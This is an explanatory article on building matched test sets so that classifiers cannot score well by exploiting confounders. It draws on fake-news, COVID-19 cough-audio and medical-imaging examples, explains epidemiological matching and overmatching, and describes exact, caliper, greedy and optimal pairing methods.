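# Matched test sets: pairing positive and negative cases so that a classifier cannot score by shortcut

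## Shortcuts, confounders and what matching does to them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays with and without a fracture, genuine and fake news, or the coughs of infected and healthy people. To build most classifiers, developers collect cases, label each with the right answer, and let a learning algorithm adjust the program until its outputs agree with the labels. They then measure its performance on a test set, which consists of labelled cases that were not used in training. A test case is positive if it has the property the classifier is meant to detect and negative if it doesn't.

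In a matched test set, every positive case has a negative partner with a similar value of some other variable, such as the patient's age or the make of the scanner. Researchers match cases because a classifier can score well on an ordinary test set by detecting something that accompanies the property it is meant to detect. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on finding such problems in medical images, notes that classifiers for collapsed lung on chest X-rays have relied on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the classifier would be useful for patients who don't have one yet. A high score on a test set where many patients have drains is no evidence that it works for them.

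### A fake-news detector that recognises a news agency

The same thing happens with ordinary text. A widely used collection called "Fake and Real News" pairs 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Published classifiers tell the two groups apart with accuracies above 0.99. Verma (2026) audited the collection in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* and found the word "Reuters" in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that labels an article genuine if it contains "Reuters" and fake otherwise therefore gets more than 99% of the collection right without assessing whether anything in the article is true. The same rule would accept a false story with a Reuters dateline and reject a true one from any other newsroom.

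The agency's name is a confounder here, meaning a variable that correlates with the label in the data and that a classifier can detect from the input, but that is not what the classifier should detect. A shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label through a confounder. Usage varies widely between fields. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) finds the same problem under several names, among them "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on the questioner's facial expressions. Causal inference defines a confounder more strictly, as a common cause of two other variables. The direction of causation matters less for a test set, because any detectable variable that correlates with the label can make a shortcut possible.

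The survey also distinguishes two origins of shortcuts. Waterbirds spend their time near water, so the background of a photograph would predict the kind of bird even in a perfectly representative sample. The link between Reuters and truth, however, comes from how somebody put the collection together.

Most classifiers output a score, such as an estimated probability that the article is fake, and let the user choose the threshold above which the answer is yes. The usual summary of these scores is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing has 0.5. When Verma randomly shuffled the labels to remove any link between text and label, the same training procedure produced an AUC of 0.4974, compared with 0.9995 for the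 true labels.

The 0.9995 was measured after Verma had deleted the agency's name and all duplicate articles. The two classes still differed in house style, with attribution phrases and weekday datelines in one and "featured image" and "watch" in the other. Deleting the thousand most predictive words as well lowered a simple model's F1 score only from 0.98 to 0.93 (F1 combines the share of fakes the model finds with the share of its alarms that are right). Removing a confounder from the input is therefore harder than it looks. Matching leaves the input as it is and changes which cases are in the test.

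### Why a random split does not expose the shortcut

Developers usually make a test set by random split: they shuffle all their cases, train on perhaps 80% and test on the rest. This guards well against memorisation, because a classifier that has only stored its training cases will fail on new ones. But a classifier that relies on a shortcut will still score well, because both parts come from the same pool and the confounder has the same association with the label in each, apart from sampling noise. About 99% of the genuine articles in the test part carry the agency's name, just as in the training part. A bigger test set does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading score.

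In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had used location and not shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test on pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule a network has adopted, but a test that varies size at random would rule out pixel-counting.

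No learning algorithm can always avoid the wrong rule using the training data alone. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves that for any algorithm there is a family of situations, differing only in how the confounder is related to the label, where some predictor is 90% accurate in every situation but the algorithm, trained on data from one, does no better than chance in another. Avoiding this failure requires knowledge from outside the training data, such as which variable is the confounder. Matching is one way to use that knowledge.

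Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, point out that a confounder should do little harm to accuracy as long as its association with the label stays the same between training and use. Their example is a program that guesses from tweets whether somebody smokes. If 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training data smoke, the program will treat signs of female authorship as signs of smoking. This shortcut improves accuracy on new users with the same proportions, but lowers it on users among whom only 10% of the women smoke.

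So the random-split score is a fair estimate of how the classifier will perform on new cases if they contain the same associations as the data set. But associations created by how the data were assembled, like the one between Reuters and truth, are the least likely to exist elsewhere. Even a stable shortcut may be worthless. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) discusses brain scans in which patients tend to move more than healthy volunteers. A classifier that detects movement may keep labelling patients correctly in other hospitals, but movement can be measured more cheaply without a brain scanner.

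An obvious alternative is to test on somebody else's data. Verma tested the fake-news models on LIAR, a separate set of 1,267 political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57. This is strong evidence that the original scores did not measure truthfulness, but the LIAR statements average 18 words against 415 in the articles, so the fall reflects both the loss of the shortcut and a change of genre. A split by date had the opposite problem because it left the shortcut in place. Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, and performance hardly changed, since the agency's style had stayed the same. Ideally, a test would break the link between confounder and label while changing as little else as possible.

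### Matching in epidemiology

Epidemiologists faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. In a case-control study, they compare the past exposures of people who have a disease (cases) with those of people who do not (controls). *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* describes the most famous example. In 1950 Doll and Hill, who suspected that tarmac or car fumes were causing the rise in lung cancer, compared lung cancer patients with matched controls and found that smoking was far more common among the patients. The controls were matched because a random group of people without cancer may differ from patients in age, sex or race, and any of these can produce a spurious difference in exposure. *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* adds that if cases and random controls hardly overlap in age, no later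 calculation can adjust for the difference, whereas matching provides comparable controls.

Matching carries over from epidemiology to test sets, but it serves a different purpose there. An epidemiologist wants to know how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease in the population, and matching by itself can distort that estimate. *Thrombosis after Travel*, a commentary, illustrates this with a study of blood clots in which the controls were the patients' partners. Partners tend to travel together, so the controls had travelled more than the population they represented. A naive comparison would have made travel look safer than it is, so the investigators had to correct for the matching in their analysis. Someone testing a classifier only wants to know whether its score separates positives from negatives when the confounder no longer can. A matched set tests this directly, although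 a related bias comes up later.

The simplest case involves two groups of images. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) describes a model that was meant to tell them apart but learned to recognise the scanner's manufacturer instead, because the two groups came mostly from different manufacturers. On a test set in which half of each group comes from manufacturer A and half from manufacturer B, the model's accuracy is 50%.

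### Why a rule that uses only the confounder scores exactly 0.5

The argument behind this holds for any kind of confounder and for rules of any complexity, including those a large neural network computes. Y is the label (1 for a positive case, 0 for a negative one), Z is the confounder, which can be one variable or several, and S is the classifier's score. Suppose S depends on Z alone, so S = g(Z) for some function g.

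The claim is that S has an AUC of 0.5 if P(Y=1 | Z=z), the share of positives among cases with confounder value z, is the same number p for every z in the test set.

For the proof, note first that the overall share of positives, P(Y=1), must also be p, since it is an average of the shares at the separate values. Bayes' rule then gives

P(Z=z | Y=1) = P(Y=1 | Z=z) · P(Z=z) / P(Y=1) = p · P(Z=z) / p = P(Z=z).

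The same calculation with 1 − p in place of p gives P(Z=z | Y=0) = P(Z=z). Positives and negatives therefore have the same distribution of Z and, because S is a function of Z, the same distribution of S. If we draw one positive and one negative at random, their scores are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be higher. The probability that the positive scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie, is therefore 0.5.

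The proof does not require p to be one half. A set with one positive to every four negatives also works, provided the ratio is the same at every value of Z. The proof also holds for any balanced set, meaning any test set in which the confounder is independent of the label, whether or not researchers used matching to build it. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to training. In its example, cows and penguins are equally likely to stand on grass or on snow, so the background alone no longer predicts the animal.

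With one-to-one matching on exact values, there is an even simpler proof, which applies to the actual cases in the set and doesn't use probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives each case a score g that depends only on the confounder. Take any two pairs, one with confounder value a and the other with value b. Comparing the positive of the first pair with the negative of the second compares g(a) with g(b), and comparing the positive of the second with the negative of the first compares g(b) with g(a). If the positive scores higher in one comparison, the positive scores lower in the other, and if g(a) equals g(b), both are ties. A comparison counts for one point if the positive scores higher and half a point if there is a tie, so the two comparisons together give one point out of two. Comparisons within a pair are always ties and give half a point each. The total over all comparisons is therefore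 exactly half the maximum, however many pairs there are.

### The counts from the UK audio data

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported that a program could recognise the infection from the sound of a cough. The UK Health Security Agency collected a data set to check this, and Pigoli, Baker and colleagues designed the tests in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (2022). Each volunteer recorded coughs, breaths and a spoken sentence, filled in a questionnaire about symptoms, and had a result from a PCR test, the standard laboratory test. Removing incomplete entries left 37,018 submissions, of which 13,199 were positive.

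The volunteers came through two routes. Test and Trace was the public testing service, which people used because they had symptoms, had met an infected person or had a positive rapid test. At first, the study's organisers contacted its users only after a positive result. REACT-1 was a survey that tested a random sample of the population, most of whom were healthy. The table below gives the resulting counts, and its last column gives the number of pairs that one-to-one matching on the variable can form.

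| | Positive cases | Negative cases | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any symptom | 12,753 | 5,548 | 5,548 |
| No symptom | 446 | 18,271 | 446 |
| Total when matching on symptoms | 13,199 | 23,819 | 5,994 |
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 | 164 |
| Total when matching on recruitment route | 13,199 | 23,819 | 1,126 |

Of the people with a symptom, 70% had the infection, compared with 2.4% of those without one. The rule "any symptom means infected" therefore correctly labels 12,753 of the 13,199 positives, a sensitivity of 0.966, and 18,271 of the 23,819 negatives, a specificity of 0.767. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.87 here. Comparing randomly drawn pairs of one positive and one negative gives the same result. Only the positive has a symptom in 74.1% of pairs, the two tie in 25.1%, and only the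 negative has a symptom in 0.8%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.741 + 0.251/2, or 0.87.

An audio classifier has no access to the questionnaire, so it would have to detect symptoms from the sound. If it scores a person with symptoms above a person without them with probability A, and nothing else in the recordings is associated with infection, its AUC for infection is 0.5 + 0.733 × (A − 0.5), where 0.733 is the sensitivity of the symptom rule plus its specificity minus one. A symptom detector with A = 0.9 would reach 0.79. Asking people about their symptoms would be easier and give at least as much information, though many readers would take an AUC of 0.79 as a sign of a promising COVID-19 test.

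Matching on symptoms pairs positives with negatives within strata, which are groups of cases that share one combination of values of the matching variables. A single yes-or-no variable gives two strata. Among people with symptoms there are only 5,548 negatives, so 5,548 positives can be paired and the other 7,205 are dropped. Among people without symptoms there are only 446 positives, each paired with one of the 18,271 negatives. The matched set has 5,994 pairs, or 11,988 submissions, about 32% of the original number. In this set, 5,548 of the 5,994 positives have a symptom, and so do 5,548 of the negatives. The symptom rule still finds 92.6% of the positives but now clears only 7.4% of the negatives, and the average of the two is exactly 0.5. The factor 0.733 in the formula is now zero, so a program that detects only symptoms scores 0.5 however well it detects them.

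The recruitment route is an even stronger confounder. Labelling everyone who came through Test and Trace as infected, and everyone else as uninfected, gives an AUC of 0.97 on the full data. Matching on the route alone keeps 1,126 pairs (962 from Test and Trace and 164 from REACT-1), or about 6% of the submissions. Fewer cases can be paired when a confounder follows the label more closely. In Verma's news collection of 44,898 articles, matching on the agency's name would leave roughly 180 pairs. Matching on the subject field would leave none, because its values differ completely between the fake and the genuine articles.

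### Scores that mix the confounder with real signal

Chyzhyk and colleagues conclude that if a classifier scores above 0.5 on a set of this kind, its predictions do not come entirely from the confounder, Z. They may still come partly from it, because the proof covers only scores that are functions of Z alone, and most real classifiers combine whatever information is useful.

A plain AUC on matched data can understate a classifier's genuine signal when the classifier also uses the matched variable. Suppose an audio classifier detects a genuine sign of infection that follows a bell curve in both groups and is on average one standard deviation stronger in positives than in negatives. On its own, this sign has an AUC of 0.76. The classifier also adds two standard deviations to the score of everyone with a symptom. With the symptom proportions of the UK data, its AUC would be 0.92 before matching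 and 0.74 after. The matched figure is slightly below 0.76 because the symptom bonus now only adds noise, raising negatives above positives as often as the reverse. If half of the people in the matched set had symptoms, instead of 93%, the AUC would fall to 0.69. This effect is related to the epidemiologists' bias toward finding nothing.

A confounder can also legitimately improve a classifier's predictions. A child's height is a poor sign of stunted growth unless the child's age is known. On a test set matched on age, age alone has an AUC of 0.5, but age and height together predict better than height alone. A classifier that estimates age to interpret height is doing what a doctor does, and this should not count as a shortcut. But the same mechanism can produce a rule that fails on other data. Puli and colleagues study features that mix the label and the confounder, such as a measurement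 equal to the label minus the confounder plus some noise. In balanced data, where the label and confounder are independent, this measurement rises with the label and helps predict it. Where the confounder rises twice as fast as the label, the measurement falls as the label rises, so a rule that did well on the balanced data points the wrong way. They show that it is safer to rely on quantities for which also knowing the confounder would not improve prediction of the label. In their example, a second measurement equals the label plus the confounder, so adding the two measurements cancels the confounder.

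### Variables that nobody matched

The other, wider gap is that equal shares of positives at every value of Z do not guarantee equal shares at every value of another variable W. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) tested the audio classifiers on matched recordings and found much weaker performance. They write that after matching, a classifier can still use either a real acoustic sign of the disease or confounders that nobody measured.

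In the UK data, matching on symptoms barely weakens the recruitment-route shortcut. Pigoli and colleagues also report symptoms by recruitment route: 13,256 of the people with symptoms came from Test and Trace and 5,045 from REACT-1. Together with the counts in the table, these figures nearly determine the mix of recruitment routes in the 5,994 symptom-matched pairs. The only unknown is how many of the 164 REACT-1 positives had symptoms, and it makes little difference. If the partners are chosen at random within each stratum, about 97 to 99% of the positives in the matched set come from Test and Trace, and 89 to 91% of the negatives come from REACT-1. On this test set, the symptom rule's AUC falls to 0.5, but the rule "Test and Trace, therefore infected" would still have an AUC of about 0.94, compared with 0.97 before matching. Matching on route alone weakens the unmatched shortcut somewhat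 more, lowering the symptom rule's AUC from 0.87 to between 0.67 and 0.68.

A classifier could use the recruitment route as a shortcut only if the route went with some audible difference between recordings. Coppock and colleagues note that people in Test and Trace usually took their PCR test within days of noticing symptoms, whereas test dates in REACT-1 were more or less fixed in advance, so the two groups may have recorded themselves at different stages of an illness. They also mention unreported symptoms and the sound of the room as possible confounders.

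People have often guessed wrong about what a classifier can detect. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans, although nothing in a knee should reveal this. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks had exploited differences such as those between X-ray machines and clinical sites, and when the researchers blocked one of these cues, the networks began using another that they had not used before. Matching the test set on clinical site alone would therefore still have let the networks use differences between machines. Pigoli and colleagues matched on several variables together, combining recruitment route, symptoms, age and gender in the same strata.

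## Which variables to match on

Any correlation between a confounder and the label can create a shortcut, but the reason for the correlation matters when researchers choose what to match on. Matching on recruitment route removes a correlation that arose from how the UK study found its volunteers. Matching on symptoms also removes a correlation caused by the infection itself, so a classifier that finds infected people reasonably well could score low on the matched set.

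### Causes, consequences and selection

A variable can be a common cause of the label and of features of the input:

disease ← age → X-ray

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) used chest X-rays from patients whose mean age was 51.3 years if they had an effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 48.2 if they did not. When they removed cases to widen this gap to 11.2 years, their classifier's AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, although the fluid was no easier to see. Age is a standard matching variable for this reason. Brown and colleagues add that a medical classifier may be right to use such a variable if it affects the real risk, as sex does for breast cancer. Because doctors already know a patient's age, matching on age is a useful way to measure how well a classifier separates patients of the same age, but it doesn't settle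 whether the classifier should use age.

A variable can also be a consequence of the label that affects the input in turn, which makes it a mediator:

infection → cough → recording

Finally, the association can come from the way people or cases got into the data:

infection → joining the study ← cough → recording

Here infection and cough both influence who joins the study, which can create or strengthen an association between them among the participants. Researchers in causal inference call joining the study a collider, because arrows from infection and cough both point to it in a causal diagram. A variable can have several of these roles at once. In the UK data, a cough is both a consequence of infection and a reason for being in the study.

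An analyst cannot determine a variable's role from correlations alone. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated biobank for testing AI systems that do research, was built with all three structures. In one, body mass index (BMI) affects both the level of a protein and the severity of a disease. In another, the disease raises the protein level. In the third, only the 20% of people with the highest selection score have scans, and that score depends on both the disease and a protein. Each structure can produce a correlation between protein and disease, so an analyst needs to know how the data arose to tell them apart.

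### How enrolment strengthened the link between symptoms and infection

The collider is the least intuitive of these. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) give the example of wounds and disease, which may be unrelated in the population but can both cause death. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease, because something other than a wound must have caused their death.

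Coppock and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their volunteers. In their model, infection, symptoms, age and gender all influence whether somebody enrols. They compare the enrolled sample with an illustrative general population in which 2% of people are infected, and 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected have symptoms. The last column of the table below divides the enrolled share by the population share.

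| | General population | Enrolled sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 1.3% | 33.4% | 25.7 |
| Infected, no symptoms | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.9 |
| Not infected, with symptoms | 19.6% | 17.5% | 0.9 |
| Not infected, no symptoms | 78.4% | 47.8% | 0.6 |

Having symptoms made enrolment about 1.5 times as likely among uninfected people and about 14 times as likely among infected people. This difference strengthens the link between symptoms and infection in the enrolled sample, where the odds ratio (the odds of infection with symptoms divided by the odds without) is about 70. If symptoms had multiplied the chance of enrolling by the same factor in both groups, the odds ratio would have stayed at about 7.

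The correlation between symptoms and infection rises from 0.15 in the general population to 0.66 in the enrolled sample. Part of this rise occurs because 35% of the enrolled people were infected, compared with 2% of the population, and the correlation depends on the share infected. Enrolling the same share of infected people without regard to symptoms would have given a correlation of about 0.45. The AUC of the rule "any symptom means infected" doesn't depend on that share, so it isolates the effect of selection better. It rises from 0.73 to 0.85, nearly all because the enrolled sample has almost no infected people without symptoms, whom the rule would have missed.

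Coppock and colleagues describe two harms of biased enrolment. A real symptom of the disease becomes a better predictor in the study than it is elsewhere, and variables with no causal link to the infection, such as gender or an unrelated symptom, can become predictive merely because they influence who enrols.

Filtering data after collecting it can also introduce selection. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses tests of whether a language model's written reasoning determines its answer. Some of these tests keep only the questions that the model answered correctly. A model can reach a correct answer by following its written reasoning or by some other route, so the two can become associated among correct answers even if they were independent before filtering. The paper's experiments detected no use of another route, so the risk remains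 theoretical in that setting.

### Variables that the target itself causes

Matching can bias a result or make it less precise, which epidemiologists call overmatching. Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*, illustrate the bias with oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining. Oestrogen can thicken the lining, which is a step towards cancer, so a study that matches women on thickening misses part of oestrogen's effect. Their example of lost precision is matching on yellow fingers in a study of smoking and lung cancer. Yellow fingers don't cause cancer, so matching on them removes no bias, but it makes patients and controls more alike in how much they smoke and so leaves less difference in smoking to compare.

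In a test set, the disease affects the input through the mediator, and matching on the mediator blocks that path. Considine (2019), in *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease*, warns that this makes a valid marker look worse than it is, because the controls come to resemble the patients in everything associated with the matched variable. For example, matching lowers the symptom rule's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50. Of the 0.35 lost, about 0.12 was an artefact of enrolment and 0.23 was the ordinary association between being infected and having symptoms.

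Coppock and colleagues nevertheless matched on symptoms, because they want an audio test to detect a sound that COVID-19 causes, that is common in infected people and rare in others, and that people cannot identify for themselves. They add the last condition because a questionnaire measures recognisable symptoms more simply than a microphone does, and because those symptoms influence who enrols, which makes their association with infection in the study untrustworthy.

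One objection to matching on symptoms is that a cough caused by the virus is evidence of the virus, whoever notices it. A screening program might run in places where nobody fills in a questionnaire, or where people have a reason to deny that they are ill, and a score from a symptom-matched set would underestimate how well the classifier works there. The objection has less force against the second reason for matching, which is that the association between symptoms and infection is inflated. But researchers can also correct this by restoring the association to its normal strength instead of removing it.

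Coppock and colleagues also drew a test set in which 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected had symptoms, as in their general population, with equal age distributions and equal numbers of men and women. The audio classifier had an AUC of 0.733 on this set. A classifier that used questionnaire answers and demographic data had 0.757, and one that also received the audio score had 0.787. The recordings are therefore useful when nothing else is available, but the questionnaire and demographic data are slightly more informative, and adding audio to them raises the AUC by only 0.03. Whether that gain was worthwhile depended on how common the infection was and how much harm isolating healthy people would do.

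The choice therefore depends on what the user of the classifier already knows. If the symptoms are known, matching on them is appropriate because it tests whether the recording helps to separate infected from uninfected people with the same symptoms. However, matching biases estimates of how much the recording adds, so the size of the benefit is harder to measure. If the symptoms are unknown, it is better to match on recruitment route, age and gender, and to ensure that symptoms have their normal association with infection in the test set.

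Sometimes nobody knows whether a variable is a mediator. Considine, Khashan and Kenny (2019), in *Screening for Preterm Birth*, looked for substances in pregnant women's blood that predict preterm birth. Researchers disagree about whether BMI is a confounder of preterm birth or a step towards it. The team had two control groups for its roughly 50 cases, one matched on age and the other on age and BMI. They used only the age-matched group to find candidate substances, partly to avoid overmatching, and then combined both groups to assess those candidates. Separate scores for the two groups would have been more informative, since similar scores would have suggested that the uncertainty about BMI hardly mattered.

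### An audit of the recorded variables

A data set may record dozens of variables, and people tend to think first of age, sex and race. Drenkow and colleagues propose a systematic audit, which extends the method of *Data AUDIT* (2023) from images to text and tables. The audit has two parts because a variable can serve as a shortcut only if it predicts the label and can be detected in the input.

The first part measures "utility", the association between the variable and the label, using mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A). H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the variable A is known. After rescaling, 0 means no association and 1 means the variable determines the label.

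The second part measures "detectability", how well a program can predict the variable from the input. The researchers divide the data into several subsets, train a network on all but one to predict the variable, and apply it to the one left out. They repeat this until every case has a prediction, then calculate the mutual information between predicted and true values. They rank the variables by the two results together.

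Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task is to tell malignant from benign. It gave these results:

| Variable | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
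| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, image height and image width are the highest priorities for matching, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from. The network could predict the original height and width even though the researchers had resized all pictures to the same dimensions. Skin colour is fairly detectable but is not associated with the label in this collection, so matching on it is a low priority.

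To test whether a utility as small as 0.05 matters, the researchers added an artificial mark to the pictures, varied how closely it followed the label, and tested the trained networks on pictures where the mark indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the real variables, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and its relationship with the label was completely reversed in the test. Utility values are not comparable between data sets, so the audit can rank variables but cannot set a universal threshold.

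When the label affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray, a network may seem to detect a variable when it is only detecting the label. In the UK data, a network could predict that somebody came through Test and Trace by detecting the infection, since nearly all the infected came that way. The remedy is to train one network on positives only and another on negatives only, so that the label cannot help. This remedy is wrong when the input determines the label, for example when annotators read a sentence and judge its tone. Comparing only sentences with the same label would then create false associations, just as looking only at dead patients makes wounds and disease seem related.

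The ranking is only a starting point. A mediator scores highly on both parts, so someone who knows the subject still has to decide each variable's role. A variable with no overall association can also matter within subgroups. Pigoli and colleagues found no association between gender and infection in the UK data, whereas the median ages of infected and uninfected people differed by 12 years. Coppock and colleagues matched on gender anyway. This can be sensible, because an excess of infected men among people with symptoms and an excess of infected women among the rest would cancel out overall. But Wacholder and colleagues point out that matching on a variable unrelated to the disease only wastes cases, so it is worth checking for an association within subgroups first.

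The audit also does not show whether a classifier uses a variable. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, predicting it with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for networks trained on data with the same age distribution in both classes, and by 47% for networks trained on the data with the widened age gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* that the close association between recruitment source and infection in the UK data justifies a matched test but does not prove that audio classifiers exploit recruitment source. This uncertainty is tolerable when choosing variables, because matching on a variable the classifier ignores should have little effect on its score, unless the disease causes that variable. Matching does, however, reduce the number of usable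 cases.

### Missing and coarse records

Researchers can sometimes match on a recorded variable in place of one they did not record. Wacholder and colleagues suggest neighbourhood or telephone exchange as a proxy for social and environmental differences that are hard to measure. In the UK study, Coppock and colleagues matched on recruitment route partly to balance unmeasured differences in when people took their tests.

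If a variable is missing for some cases, its absence may be a confounder. Drenkow and colleagues audited the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, with death as the label, and found that many of the most detectable variables indicated whether a value was missing, such as a temperature reading. Hospitals differ in which tests they order, and He and colleagues note that a pattern of unanswered questions can be typical of one recruitment site.

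When some cases lack a value for a matching variable, researchers can drop them or treat "missing" as a value and pair them with each other. Dropping them is another form of selection and, like enrolment, can create associations. Pigoli and colleagues dropped incomplete submissions after finding no systematic difference between them and the complete ones. Pairing missing with missing keeps more cases and balances the number of missing values between positives and negatives, but the true values may still differ between the two groups.

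When a variable is recorded in coarse categories, matched people can still differ within a category. How much this matters depends on the number of categories. Suppose infected people are on average one year younger than their uninfected partners within every ten-year age band. Age then separates the two groups with an AUC of about 0.6 within a band. But with six equally full bands, most comparisons are between people from different bands, where matching has balanced the ages, so the AUC over the whole set is only about 0.52.

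Matching on a yes-or-no symptom question offers much less protection. Suppose that infected people with symptoms tend to have slightly worse ones than uninfected people with symptoms, so that severity separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.6. In the 907-pair matched test set that Coppock and colleagues used, 93% of people have a symptom. At that proportion, if pairs were matched only on the yes-or-no question, a program that detects only severity would score an AUC of 0.59. Coppock and colleagues matched on several specific symptoms, including cough, sore throat, shortness of breath and a runny or blocked nose. This narrows the differences within a stratum but still does not account for how bad each symptom is. Finer categories help only if people answer accurately. The UK survey offered height and weight as ranges, and a noticeable number of people chose the lowest range for both. Pigoli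 and colleagues suspect that these people picked the first option on the form.

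## How matched test sets are built

After choosing the matching variables, a tester has a table with one row per case, giving its label and its value for each variable. Pairing and weighting procedures use only this table, not the X-rays or recordings themselves or any classifier's scores. Most of these procedures come from studies of medical treatments, in which researchers compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. In a test set, the positives correspond to the treated patients and the negatives to the untreated ones.

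### Exact matching within strata

The pair counts for the UK audio data come from exact matching. In each stratum, the tester keeps equal numbers of positives and negatives, drawing at random from whichever group is larger. This becomes harder as variables are added, because each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of strata. Ten such variables define 1,024 strata, and any stratum with only positives or only negatives contributes no pairs.

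Pigoli and colleagues matched the UK recordings on nine variables and still obtained 984 pairs, because they planned the training-test split with matching in mind. The scarce cases were uninfected people from Test and Trace and infected people from REACT-1. Each pair matched on recruitment route needs one of them, so a random 30% of the data, which would have contained about 340, could have produced no more than about 340 pairs. The researchers put all 1,126 in the test data. Every Test and Trace participant left in the training data was therefore infected and every REACT-1 participant was not, so no training case contradicted the route shortcut. This split severely tests whether classifiers rely on the route, but a low score may partly reflect the training data, and the same kind of classifier might do better after training on a more balanced sample.

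Exact matching on a continuous variable such as age requires dividing it into bands, and Pigoli and colleagues used ten-year bands. If a band starts at 50, people aged 49 and 50 can never form a pair, but people aged 40 and 49 can. Narrower bands make the people in each pair more alike but leave more strata with only one class.

### Nearest neighbours within a caliper

Matching by distance avoids these arbitrary edges. For each positive, the tester finds the unused negative with the closest value and accepts it if the difference is within the caliper. If no negative is close enough, the tester drops the positive. This method is easy to combine with exact matching on other variables. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tested models for retinal photographs and chest X-rays on pairs of the same sex whose ages differed by at most two years.

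Each negative can usually appear in only one pair. Allowing reuse gives every positive its closest match, but a negative with unusual values may then appear in many pairs and strongly influence the result.

A caliper limits how far partners can differ, but not in which direction. If the data include fewer healthy people at older ages, a 70-year-old patient has more potential partners aged 68 than 72, so the patients in the matched set may still be slightly older on average than the healthy people.

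### Greedy and optimal pairing

The nearest-neighbour procedure is greedy, meaning that it never revisits a pair it has formed, so the result can depend on the order in which it goes through the positives. Suppose the positives are aged 60 and 70, the negatives are aged 50 and 66, and the caliper is 10 years. If the procedure starts with the 60-year-old, it chooses the 66-year-old, the closer negative. The 70-year-old then stays unmatched because the remaining negative is 20 years younger, and the set has one pair. If it starts with the 70-year-old, it forms two pairs, 70 with 66 and 60 with 50.

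*Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* (Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible matching orders: highest value first, lowest value first, closest pair first, and random. In the age example, highest-first and closest-first both find two pairs and lowest-first finds one, though other ages could reverse this result.

Optimal matching considers all permissible pairings together, so the result does not depend on the order in which cases are matched. It chooses the set with the most pairs and, if several sets tie, the one with the smallest total distance. In the example, it pairs 60 with 50 and 70 with 66. The algorithm can split an existing pair if new pairings reduce the total distance (Ngo, Inouye and colleagues, 2017, *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies*). Optimal matching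 takes more computing time than greedy matching, but the difference matters only for large data sets.

Ngo and colleagues compared optimal and greedy matching in a study of delirium after surgery in older patients, with 49 eligible cases and 143 eligible controls. Each pair had to match exactly on four variables, including sex and type of surgery, and fall within a caliper on age and cognitive score. With calipers of up to three years and three points, both methods found the same number of pairs. With calipers of four, optimal matching found 34 pairs and greedy matching found 32. With calipers of five, optimal matching found 39 and greedy matching found 34, but the larger set was less closely matched, with a mean distance of 3.79 instead of 3.01. The two methods give similar results in large populations, according to *Propensity Score and Instrumental Variable Techniques in Observational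 Transplantation Studies*, presumably because a good substitute is usually available.

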